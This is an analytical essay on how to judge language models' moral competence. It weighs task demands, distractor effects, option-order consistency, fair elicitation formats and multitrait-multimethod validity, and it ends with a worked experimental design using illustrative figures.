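A model's low score on a moral test is excusable only if the task demand that caused it lies outside moral competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, require that the demand lower performance and be conceptually independent of the ability being tested. An experiment can show whether a demand lowers performance, but whether the demand is independent depends on what we take moral competence to be.

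On a correct-verdict account, a competent judge reaches the right answers under good conditions. On a right-reasons account, like that of Haas and colleagues, the morally relevant considerations must also produce those answers. On a reliable-conduct account, which is closer to virtue ethics, the judge must also act well when tired, hurried or annoyed. The table shows what each account implies for seven disputed demands.

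| Demand | Correct verdicts | Right reasons | Reliable conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping a verdict to a letter | Outside | Outside | Inside only if the job uses such codes |
| Keeping two cases apart | Inside only if the question compares them | Inside only if the question compares them | Inside if the job involves several cases |
| Noticing relevant features unprompted | Outside | Inside | Inside |
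| Weighing them | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Giving reasons | Outside | Disputed | Outside |
| Staying consistent when options are reordered | Outside | Inside, except near a tie | Inside, except near a tie |
| Ignoring irrelevant cues | Outside | Inside | Inside |

### From letters to reasons

Mapping a verdict to a letter is the easiest demand to treat as extraneous to moral competence. Someone who judges Ethan correctly and then ticks the wrong box has made a clerical error. The size of the problem also depends on the test. Huang cautions that the strength of GPT-5.6-Luna's tendency to affirm is specific to his way of reversing the question's verb. But the demand is arguably part of moral competence when a model has to act. In the chemical leak dilemma of Libert and colleagues, the model intervenes by entering a code. If it decides to intervene but enters the wrong code, the leak continues,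 so acting reliably in that job includes entering the right code.

Each question in Moral Scenarios describes two unrelated acts. Keeping them apart looks extraneous to moral competence there, because mixing up two cases would lower the score in any subject. But some moral questions require comparing cases. A teacher deciding whether two pupils deserve the same punishment must remember which of them started the fight, and confusing them leads to an injustice.

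One reason to treat noticing as a separate ability is that a judge can rely on lawyers to bring out the relevant facts, and a model that only receives prepared summaries could rely on whoever writes them. Another is that the models Kilov and colleagues tested got worse at identifying features in the new cases without getting significantly worse at reaching conclusions. The philosopher Iris Murdoch, on the other hand, put attention to other people at the center of moral life. Someone who never notices that a colleague is being humiliated won't ask whether to step in, however well they would answer that question in an exam.

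Weighing moral considerations against each other is hard to exclude from moral competence on any account. A model that recognizes that someone is lying and that the lie protects a surprise party, but can't tell which matters more, has not reached a verdict. The best reason to excuse a model's failure at weighing is that the test may measure it badly. Dividing 100 points among considerations requires a numerical scale that people with good moral judgment may never use, and a rubric that expects one particular balance partly tests whether the model agrees with whoever wrote it.

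Philosophers disagree about whether moral competence requires the ability to give reasons. Nomy Arpaly discusses Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. She argues that Huck is responding to a good moral reason, Jim's humanity, though he couldn't state it. If she is right, people can act for the right reasons without being able to give them. Alison Hills sets a higher standard for moral understanding, which requires being able to explain in one's own words why an act is wrong and to reach the right conclusion in similar cases. Even by Hills's standard, a language model's fluent explanation is weak evidence of understanding, since it can leave out the cue that changed the model's answer, as in Kim and Flanigan's study.

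### Consistency is easy to train

A model that reverses its verdict when two options swap places can't be right both times, and the order of the options is never a moral reason. Libert and colleagues therefore treat stability as a minimum requirement that a model must meet before anyone can ask whether its values are right. When the options are nearly tied, though, a judge still has to choose, and taking the first option is no worse than tossing a coin.

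Order can also have a large effect on a model whose other judgments are fairly good. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, asked two Gemma-4 models which of two arguments on the same topic was better. Even where people's preference was strongest, the smaller model changed its choice with the order in 22.7% of pairs, compared with 2.6% for the larger one. When their choices were stable, the two models agreed with people about equally often (78.5% and 80.4%). The smaller model's stable choices may cover easier pairs, since it left a third of all pairs unresolved, compared with about a tenth for the larger model.

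Consistency may be part of moral competence, but a model can become more consistent without judging any better. The same researchers trained the small model to write better arguments about dilemmas from classic novels. After training, reversing the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous moral scenarios, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. In 44.0% of cases, it sided with whoever told the story and switched sides when the other party told it, compared with 45.3% before training. A few arbitrary worked examples in the prompt, without any training, reduced verdict changes from reversing the options to 4.3%.

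### A drunk man at the station

Ignoring irrelevant cues is harder to classify. Hu and Frank list inhibition and attention among the processes that are separate from the target ability in people, particularly children. But *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023), which is about word meaning, describes performance as competent when the relevant properties cause it and other properties don't affect it. By that definition, a judge whose verdict depends on a smell is less competent.

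Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* with 30 short passages and 30 images, each set split evenly into positive, neutral and negative items. One positive passage describes a leisurely Saturday breakfast, a neutral one describes untangling your hair after a party, and a negative one describes a foul-smelling drunk man grabbing your sleeve at a train station. The researchers left out events that might excuse someone from their usual duties, such as a death in the family.

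In the main test, each passage was followed by the word "Later" and a MoralChoice scenario. The model had to say what it would do by answering A or B. Shaw and colleagues read the probabilities of the two answers and averaged them over both orders of the options. The table shows the average probability of the action that follows the moral rule in clear-cut cases, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run.

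| Model | No passage (%) | Positive (%) | Neutral (%) | Negative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 95.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2 | 74.7 | 75.7 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 86.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 98.8 |

The paper's headline shift of over 30% refers to Llama, which dropped 29.7 points in these averages. But Llama also dropped 20.5 points after a neutral passage and 21.5 after a pleasant one, so most of its drop has little to do with unpleasant content. Qwen is a better example of the effect the researchers were looking for, because it dropped 11.9 points after a negative passage but did not drop after a neutral one.

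GPT-4.1 lost only about one point, but the change looks larger as a ratio, because its probability of breaking the rule rose about sevenfold, from 0.18% to 1.25%. Most of that increase came from the negative content, since the probability after a neutral passage was 0.36%.

In ambiguous scenarios, negative passages lowered the average by less than five points in every model, but verdicts may still have changed. Either action in these scenarios breaks some rule, so a model that switches actions can start breaking one rule and stop breaking another, and the two changes cancel in the average.

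Shaw and colleagues also tested judgments of other people, this time with the passage in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the question). On 500 everyday acts, negative passages raised Qwen's average probability of answering "It's wrong" from 11.9% to 33.1%, compared with 16.9% after neutral ones. On 250 Reddit conflicts, negative passages lowered its probability of blaming the narrator from 48.5% to 12.4%, but neutral passages also lowered it to 22.1%, so most of the drop came from adding any passage. Images shifted the average choice in MoralChoice by only about one or two points in the two models tested.

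### Noise or a failure of competence?

The shift is systematic. All four models did worst after negative passages, whereas random errors would mostly cancel over ten passages and hundreds of scenarios. But a systematic error can still come from something other than moral judgment, and the explanation may differ between models.

Llama may have had trouble with the answer letters. A model that always answers "A" scores 50% when researchers average over both answer orders. Llama would get the same average scores it did if it gave a fixed letter in 44% of cases after neutral passages and 64% after negative ones, and otherwise judged as well as it did without a passage. The averages therefore fit this explanation as well as a growing willingness to do wrong. Reporting the two orders separately would help to tell these explanations apart.

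Qwen seems able to disregard the passage. When Shaw and colleagues told it to ignore irrelevant context, its drop after negative passages shrank from 11.9 points to 1.8. In a smaller test of 50 scenarios, the drop was 7.4 points without reasoning and 1.2 with it. The instruction didn't help Llama or Gemma, whose drops grew slightly.

Qwen may also have misunderstood the question. The prompt asks "Which of the following would you do?", and in one reasoning text Qwen considered how a bad mood might affect the user's decision. If Qwen was predicting what someone would do after an unpleasant experience, the passage was relevant to the question as Qwen understood it. The children asked whether it was okay to give Rob a puppy faced a similar problem. Asking what the person *should* do would show how much of the drop comes from this reading.

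Libert and colleagues describe two possible explanations for unstable verdicts. Either the model has an underlying policy and surface features distort its answers, or it has no underlying policy. Qwen's recovery fits the first explanation better, at least in clear cases. Llama's results don't favor either.

On the correct-verdict account, Qwen's drop is mostly a performance error. On the right-reasons account, its immediate answers don't meet the standard, though its answers after reasoning may. On the reliable-conduct account, the drop is a reason against deploying the model anywhere it has to answer immediately, since users often mention a bad day before asking for advice.

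### Are people any better?

Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less so. Other experiments linked disgusting smells to disapproval of gay marriage. Philosophers called situationists take such results to show that stable character traits explain less of our behavior than we assume.

At least some of this human evidence is shaky. A 2015 meta-analysis by Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin found that incidental disgust made moral judgments only slightly harsher on average, and the effect disappeared when they corrected for publication bias. The human experiments also measured different things, such as whether someone helped a stranger, so their effects can't be converted into points on Shaw and colleagues' scale. A fair comparison would give people the same passages, scenarios and two answer options as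 the models.

If people turned out to be just as distractible, that could count in the models' favor or against the people. Micah Lott, a philosopher whom Shaw and colleagues cite, argues that virtue is a skill few people fully develop. On his view, many people fall short of the standard too, so matching them doesn't mean a model meets it.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against the double standard of excusing people's mistakes as performance errors while counting a model's mistakes as evidence of incompetence. It says researchers can be consistent by discounting some errors in both people and models. Alternatively, if people's performance is closer to their competence than theorists assume, researchers can also count human errors made under matched conditions. Either rule would work for distractors, as long as researchers choose it before they see whether people or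 models did better.

### Anthropocentric bias

Millière and Rathkopf see this double standard as part of a wider anthropocentric bias. People with this bias judge models by human standards without justifying those standards, and refuse to accept that competence could take a form unlike ours. Its counterpart, anthropomorphic bias, is the tendency to attribute human qualities to models too readily. Millière and Rathkopf think researchers who want to avoid anthropomorphism often make the opposite mistake, by using the distinction between competence and performance only to discount a model's successes.

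One form of the bias, which they call auxiliary oversight, is assuming that a failed test always means the model lacks the ability. They describe two other causes of failure apart from task demands. A model may have too little computation before it must answer, which reasoning can relieve. Or it may have a process that solves the problem and another that interferes with it, as in small networks that have learned a general method for addition but still partly rely on memorized sums. Qwen's drop could be this kind of interference if a habit of continuing stories in character competes with its moral judgment, but nobody has looked inside the model to check.

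Unequal test conditions can produce the same error. In one comparison, people did better than models at tracking grammar in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as people or better.

The other form, mechanistic chauvinism, is dismissing a model's success because its method isn't human. A model that adds using a general algorithm is competent at addition even if no human uses that algorithm, but a model that only looks up memorized sums in a giant table is not. Similarly, a moral test based on the right-reasons account can check whether Ethan's intention determines the model's verdict, but it shouldn't require the model to feel sympathy for him.

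Critics can object that people are the only undisputed example of thinking in language, so the human standard is the right one. Millière and Rathkopf accept that standard as a starting point for research but not as a necessary condition. Their reply is less convincing for morality than for addition. We can check a sum without considering how people add, but many philosophers think that concern for others is part of being moral, not just how humans manage to be moral.

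### Can any failure be explained away?

The opposite worry is that a defender of the models will find an excuse for every failure, so that no result could count against the claim that they are competent. Suppose a model condemns Ethan when asked a yes/no question, and the defender blames the format. The model condemns him again in free text, so the defender says it needed time to reason. When it still condemns him after reasoning, the defender says the word "spider" must have distracted it.

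Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. This definition runs into trouble if "ideal" just means whatever conditions let the model succeed, because one correct answer would then be enough to prove competence. Skeptics can make the same mistake by attributing every success to memorization. Millière and Rathkopf are more careful, treating both success and failure as evidence that later findings can overturn.

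An excuse for a model's poor performance deserves to be taken seriously when it makes a prediction that could fail. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute about letter puzzles, in which models did worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy, while defenders replied that the scrambled version also required counting, which language models do badly. The defenders' explanation predicts that a model with a tool for counting will do well again, and it fails if the model doesn't. Hu and Frank's hypothesis could also have failed, and one of their four tasks did not support it.

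For a moral test, the defender should therefore name the demand in advance, remove it without giving away the answer, and accept the result if the score doesn't improve. The defender should also predict how the same demand will affect scores on questions that aren't about morality.

### A matched non-moral control

Suppose a researcher writes 400 pairs of moral scenarios and 400 pairs about prudence, such as leaving your umbrella at home on a dry day and before a storm. The model judges whether the character in each scenario acts wrongly or, for the prudence pairs, unwisely. In the hard format, it answers with one of four letters, as in Moral Scenarios. In the simple format, it writes out both verdicts and gets credit only if both are right. Random guessing scores 25% in either format, so it can't create the gap between formats. The scores in this table are illustrative.

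| Possible result | Moral score, hard → simple | Non-moral score, hard → simple | Difference between the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores rise | 50% → 70% | 50% → 70% | 0 points |
| Only the moral score rises | 50% → 70% | 70% → 70% | 20 points |
| Both rise, the moral score more | 50% → 70% | 60% → 70% | 10 points |

If the moral and umbrella scores both rise by 20 points, the letters impose a general demand, and the low moral score in the hard format is weak evidence about morality in particular. If only the moral score rises, formatting alone doesn't explain the problem, because the model handled the same letters well in the questions about umbrellas. In the mixed result, about half of the moral gain is general.

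With 400 pairs of each kind, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the gains is about 9 points if errors are independent, so the mixed result would be barely detectable. With 1,600 of each, it falls to about 5 points. The two sets should also be equally hard in the simple format, so that gains in points are comparable.

In their study of attention heads, Liga and colleagues compared moral phrases with non-moral controls about prudence, manners, craftsmanship and evidence that had the same length and sentence templates. Five annotators, who didn't know the intended categories, rated how moral each difference was on a scale from 0 to 3. The phrases that passed averaged 2.8 in the moral set and 0.2 in the other normative sets. The researchers also found that controls with different surrounding text made components look more specifically moral than they were. Arithmetic questions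 would be a poor control for the same reason, since they differ from moral ones in much more than subject.

The same method could help explain the distractor results, since Shaw and colleagues asked only moral questions. A researcher could put the passage about the drunk man before a choice between taking an umbrella and leaving it at home. If long passages disrupt Llama's A/B answers in general, its umbrella score should also fall by about 20 points after a neutral passage. If negative passages lower Qwen's score on moral questions but not on non-moral ones, general distraction can't explain the drop.

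The control can show that a demand is general, but not that it lies outside moral competence. The attention heads that Liga and colleagues located serve both kinds of judgment, so a format that disrupts them could lower both scores equally while impairing the process that produces moral verdicts. A gain in only the moral score doesn't prove that a model lacks moral competence either, since safety training might make it reluctant to pick a letter that clears someone of wrongdoing. If distractors lowered both scores equally, the moral errors would not count against the model's competence on the correct-verdict account, but they would on the reliable-conduct account, because the victim of the hit-and-run still gets no help.

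## Which way of eliciting a moral judgment is fair?

When a model judges Ethan correctly when answering in a sentence but wrongly when answering with a letter, someone has to decide which result counts. Researchers have defended four standards: using the least demanding format, giving models and people the same task, asking in the form in which people will use the model, and relying on what several methods agree on. Each standard suits a different purpose, and the same results can look good under one and bad under another.

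### The least demanding format

Infants aged six to nine months look at an object when someone names it, well before they can talk. Hu and Frank use this example to show that an easier response can reveal knowledge that speech would not. By the same reasoning, researchers testing whether a model can tell an accident from malice should use the format that requires the least beyond that judgment.

It is hard to know in advance which format has the lowest task demands. Hu and Frank considered demands low when a measurement resembled the model's training or limited the possible answers. Neither rule works reliably for recent chat models. The large post-trained Gemma 4 did better on grammar when asked directly, and yes/no questions introduce biases that a freely written sentence avoids.

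Trying several formats and keeping the best score creates a new error. Suppose a model's true score is 70% in each of five formats, and each test has 100 stories. Chance alone gives each result a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, so the best of five independent results will average about 75%. Researchers can avoid this by using half of the stories to choose the format and reporting the model's score on the other half.

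A more serious objection is that this standard may credit a model with an ability it never shows in use. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, small models named most of the philosophers' considerations in lists but left many of them out of their essays. Someone reading an essay doesn't benefit from considerations the model could have listed but left out.

A defender can reply that the claim concerns only what the model can do. This is worth knowing because a better prompt or more training may bring out an ability the model has, while a new prompt is unlikely to help if the ability is missing. The reply is good as long as nobody concludes that the model does something just because it can. Hu and Frank tie the choice of method to the evaluator's goal, which may be to reveal knowledge or to probe for weaknesses.

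### The same task for people and models

To show that models judge worse than people, a study has to compare them under similar constraints. Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) calls such comparisons "species-fair". Poor motor control, for example, hides what infants know about gravity. They drop their toys as if they knew nothing about it, but they stare longer at objects that seem to float.

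Firestone writes mainly about image recognition, but his three ways of making a comparison fairer also apply to moral tests.

| Approach | Example from Firestone | Possible use in a moral test |
|---|---|---|
| Give machines human limits | Researchers passed images through a model of the human retina. Alterations that still fooled machines then also fooled people who saw the images briefly | Use unpublished stories, because few people have read hundreds of discussions of the famous ones |
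| Give people machine limits | People who had to choose from a machine's fixed labels picked its strange answers more often than chance | Make people answer A or B without explaining |
| Adapt the task to each | Experimenters reward rodents with water and adults with money | Show each person one version of a story, but show the model every version in separate conversations, because only the person will remember the others |

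It is easy to overlook practice when comparing people with models. When Lakretz and colleagues compared them on nested sentences, only the people had received training. Millière and Rathkopf report that once Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models caught up, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen. In a moral test, worked examples could also teach a model which verdicts the testers want, so it is safer to give both people and models practice questions in the same format on another subject, such as cooking.

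Identical instructions can still place different demands on people and models. In the puzzles with a scrambled alphabet, for example, people can look back at the alphabet as they count. Firestone's third approach allows for this by changing the task, but it also lets researchers keep adjusting a test until an unwelcome difference disappears.

Fair tests don't always remove a difference in performance. Researchers tried to teach a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, sign language because a chimpanzee's vocal tract might prevent speech, but he still failed to learn the language's grammar. Image-recognition networks had the same two answer options as people when judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial, but the networks did no better than chance or only slightly better. Firestone argues that a difference that remains in such tests is more likely to be a real difference in competence.

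Zhu and Lazar applied the same-task standard when they asked models to write rubrics, as the philosophers had done. They acknowledge that the comparison is incomplete for essays, because only models wrote them. Without human essays, we can't tell whether a model that meets 60% of a rubric does better or worse than a person would. The rubric comparison also lacks a human baseline, which a second philosopher could provide by writing a rubric for the same dilemma. If that rubric captured only 80% of the first philosopher's points, a model that captured 85% would have done better than the second philosopher.

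### The form in which people use the model

People who rely on a model need to know what it will tell them in practice. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) recommend tests that match likely use, because real users rarely ask survey questions. They studied the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements about politics and personal morality, four degrees of agreement and no neutral option. They found 12 earlier studies that gave this test to language models, and 10 of those studies used prompts meant to force a choice.

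Röttger and colleagues showed ten models the options without insisting on a choice. Four models gave no valid answers, and even the most compliant one, a version of Mistral 7B, gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the statements. When told to choose, that version of Mistral always did, while the GPT-4 models almost never did. The Llama-2 models followed plain instructions to choose but stopped complying when the prompt added "or I will lose my job".

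GPT-3.5's answer also depended on the wording of the question. It agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend making claims about a model's behavior in a particular application rather than about its values in general.

Unconstrained answers mix moral judgment with style and company policy. Röttger and colleagues read 100 of the invalid replies and found that 95% stressed the model's inability to have an opinion, while only 6% refused to answer. A model may have learned that disclaimer as a rule for discussing controversial subjects. So if one model hedges more than another, the replies alone don't show whether the two judge differently. Someone who only wants to know what users will receive can object that the cause of the hedging doesn't matter to them.

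Removing the option to hedge can make a question artificial. In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), models could favor themselves, favor others or choose a balanced option, and every model chose the balanced option every time. The researchers then removed that option and asked, for instance, whether a friend with $100 should keep it all or donate it all. The new question can show differences between models, but few people would give a friend only those two choices.

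*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends fixed choices as a consistent and practical basis for large comparisons. It cites evidence that models' political biases point in the same direction across different questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues' results partly support this. Both models they tested stayed left-leaning and libertarian across ten paraphrases of the question, but one contradicted itself on 14 of the 62 statements and the other on 23. A fixed questionnaire may therefore capture a model's broad leaning but be a poor guide to its view on any single moral question.

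Later findings conflict on the direction of the effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values, cites one study in which cultural alignment effects became stronger when researchers removed the closed options, and other work in which multiple-choice and open-ended answers were relatively consistent. So testers can't predict what a model will say freely by applying a standard correction to its forced-choice scores.

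Models also have realistic uses besides free conversation. Huang notes that they screen content and grade other models' outputs, and these jobs often require a yes or a no. A yes/no test is the realistic test for such jobs, and users will encounter its biases in practice.

### Agreement among different methods

A verdict that appears in only one format may be a product of that format. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and comparing the correlations in a "multitrait-multimethod matrix". *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) summarizes the two requirements: measures of the same trait should correlate across methods (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should correlate less (discriminant validity).

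*Value Entanglement* (2026), a paper about models that conflate different kinds of good, includes a set of 68 sentences based on 17 acts that range from very immoral to very moral. The quality of the grammar varies independently of the morality. Suppose a model judges the morality and the grammar of each sentence, once on a numerical scale and once in words.

| Judgments compared | Invented correlation |
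|---|---|
| Morality on the scale and morality in words | 0.80 |
| Grammar on the scale and grammar in words | 0.75 |
| Morality by one method and grammar by the other | 0.15 to 0.20 |
| Morality and grammar, both in words | 0.10 |
| Morality and grammar, both on the scale | 0.50 |

The two measures of morality pass Campbell and Fiske's checks. Their correlation of 0.80 is well above zero and higher than any correlation between morality and grammar, whether the methods are the same or different. But the correlation of 0.50 between numerical ratings of morality and grammar is a concern, because the two are unrelated in these sentences. If the model itself confused them, its verbal judgments should show the same pattern. The numerical scale probably contributes to the correlation, for example by leading the model to give similar numbers to both questions.

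*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the stricter checks 360 times to personality measures for models playing assigned characters. The correlation between methods was significantly above zero in 99% of the tests, but only 68% passed all three checks. Low correlations between different traits also aren't enough to show that the methods measure those traits. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* found an average correlation of only 0.06 between two measures of the same trait, and similarly low correlations between different traits. The paper infers that neither method systematically confuses the traits, but two sets of random numbers would also have correlations near zero.

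Agreement supports a stable judgment, not a correct one, and two methods can share a bias. Suppose each method's score is the sum of the model's moral judgment, a bias common to both methods, and noise that is separate for each. If these parts are independent, with variances *J*, *B* and *N*, the correlation between the methods is

*r* = (*J* + *B*) / (*J* + *B* + *N*)

With *J* = 0.2, *B* = 0.6 and *N* = 0.2, the correlation is 0.80, although moral judgment accounts for only a fifth of the variation. Huang's three readouts agreed closely, but all used the same story texts, so a slant in how a story was told could have affected all three.

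Researchers can reduce this risk by using methods that differ more from one another. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) recommends asking about the same trait directly, in a paraphrase and in another language. A paraphrase is a weak check because it shares so much with the original question. Comparing what models say about themselves with what they do is a stricter check. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared questionnaire answers with ratings of 2,500 replies to behavioral prompts and found a gap between the two. Even if all the methods agree, researchers need cases with widely accepted answers to check whether the shared verdict is right.

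### Matching the standard to the purpose

| Purpose | Main standard | Necessary precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out whether an ability exists | Least demanding format | Use new, balanced cases so that familiarity or a fixed answer can't produce the score |
| Ranking models | Agreement among methods | Give every model the same set of formats and report any change in the order |
| Comparing models with people | Same task | Match information, practice and answer options |
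| Deciding whether to rely on a model | Form of use | Count missing and unclear verdicts, and test the exact settings users will have |

Ranking models requires testing them in several formats, because a single format may happen to suit one model. Scoring each model on its best format can also be unfair, because a model may win only because testers tried more formats on it. If the order changes between formats, testers should report a separate ranking for each.

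Whether to rely on a model also depends on how much harm its errors would do. A model that names every relevant consideration but gives bad advice in one case out of ten may be useful to a philosopher looking for objections and dangerous to someone who will follow the advice.

### A worked design

Suppose we want to test whether a model's verdict depends on what a character knew. We write 400 pairs of new stories like Ethan's. In one version the character knows about the harm, and in the other he doesn't. A panel of people confirms that what he does is clearly wrong in the first version but not in the second. A model that always gives the same verdict will score 50%.

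The non-moral control is again 400 pairs about prudence, such as leaving an umbrella at home, but here the two versions differ only in whether the character has seen the storm warning. We also put grammatical mistakes in half of the stories so that grammar can serve as a second trait in Campbell and Fiske's method.

We use a small and a large model from the same family and generation, because with an older small model we couldn't separate the effects of size from those of training. Each model answers every story eight times in each of four formats.

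| Format | Question | The eight answers |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | Did the character do something wrong? Answer A or B | Two directions of the question, two printed orders and two assignments of the letters |
| Sentence | The same question, answered in one sentence | Two directions, four times each |
| Rating | How wrong was it, from 0 to 10? | High numbers mean "wrong" in four answers and "fine" in the other four |
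| User's message | The story as a friend might tell it, ending "What do you make of this?" | Eight separate replies |

We count a rating as a condemnation if it is on the "wrong" side of the midpoint, and as no verdict if it is at the midpoint. We run everything with reasoning off and again with reasoning on, and record how many reasoning tokens the model uses. This takes 204,800 calls. Asking about the grammar of the moral stories in the first three formats adds 76,800, which brings the total to about a fifth of the number of calls in Huang's study.

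People answer the letter and sentence questions. They and the models first get the same practice questions about cooking. Each person sees only one version of a story.

Two judge models from other companies classify the written answers as "wrong", "not wrong" or "no clear verdict", and people check a sample. Refusals go in a separate category. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* similarly excluded judges from the tested model's provider and had 151 people rate a subset. Huang advises referring a case to a person when the answer is unclear, rather than treating the answer as an error and forcing a choice. If 60% of answers are right, 10% are wrong and 30% give no verdict, we report all three figures. Leaving out the answers without a verdict would raise the reported accuracy from 60% to 86%.

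The report should include:

- the exact prompts, model versions, settings and dates, since Huang also documents a model's behavior changing while its name stayed the same
- the shares of right, wrong, unclear and refused answers in each format
- separate results for each direction, order and letter assignment, as well as the average
- the demand gap in percentage points and log odds, for moral and prudence stories
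- the reasoning setting and the amount of reasoning that actually took place
- margins of error based on the number of story pairs, because repeated answers to one story don't add new cases

### One set of results under four standards

The table gives invented percentages of right answers with reasoning turned off. The bracketed figures in the last row are percentages of answers without a verdict.

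| Format | Small model, moral | Small model, prudence | Large model, moral | People, moral | People, prudence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 58 | 60 | 86 | 90 | 91 |
| Sentence | 80 | 82 | 93 | 92 | 93 |
| Rating | 78 | 79 | 92 | Not asked | Not asked |
| User's message | 45 (45) | 49 (40) | 70 (26) | Not asked | Not asked |

Suppose the least demanding format is chosen on half of the stories, the sentence format does best there, and the small model also scores 80% with it on the other half. That is far above 50%, so the small model can usually take a character's knowledge into account. It scores 22 points higher with sentences than with letters, a demand gap of 1.06 in log odds. The large model's gap is 7 points, or 0.77 in log odds, so letters hide more of the small model's ability on either scale. The small model's gap on the prudence stories is also 22 points, so letters seem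 to make the task harder in general, not just for moral judgments. But 400 pairs of each kind may be too few to detect a small demand specific to morality.

If reasoning raised the small model's letter score to 73% but left its sentence score at 80%, it would have removed part of the same obstacle, and we would have no evidence that it improved the underlying moral judgment.

The small model trails people by 32 points when answering with letters but by only 12 when answering in sentences, so most of its apparent disadvantage comes from the letters. The remaining 12 points are better evidence of a real difference, because the model and the people had the same question and practice. But the small model also trails people by 11 points on the prudence stories, so its trouble may be with keeping track of what characters know, which both kinds of story require, rather than with morality in particular.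 The large model does about as well as people when answering in sentences.

The relevant score depends on how the model is used. Someone who tells the small model about a friend's behavior gets a correct verdict less than half the time. Wrong verdicts make up 10% of all replies, and the rest give no verdict. When the model gives a verdict, it is right 82% of the time (45 out of 55), close to its score in sentences, so its low score here comes mainly from hedging. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the user needs a verdict or only help in thinking. For software that accepts only a letter, the relevant score is 58%, or 73% with reasoning, and neither is high enough to rely on.

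Judging methods by their agreement also requires correlations across stories. Suppose the small model's sentences and ratings correlate at 0.75, its letters correlate with both at only 0.20, and its moral and grammatical judgments are nearly unrelated in every format. The small model then has a fairly stable judgment that shows in its sentences and ratings but mostly not in its letters. The ranking of the two models doesn't depend on the format, because the large one scores higher in all four. But if the small model's sentences and ratings go wrong on the same stories, averaging them won't correct the mistakes.
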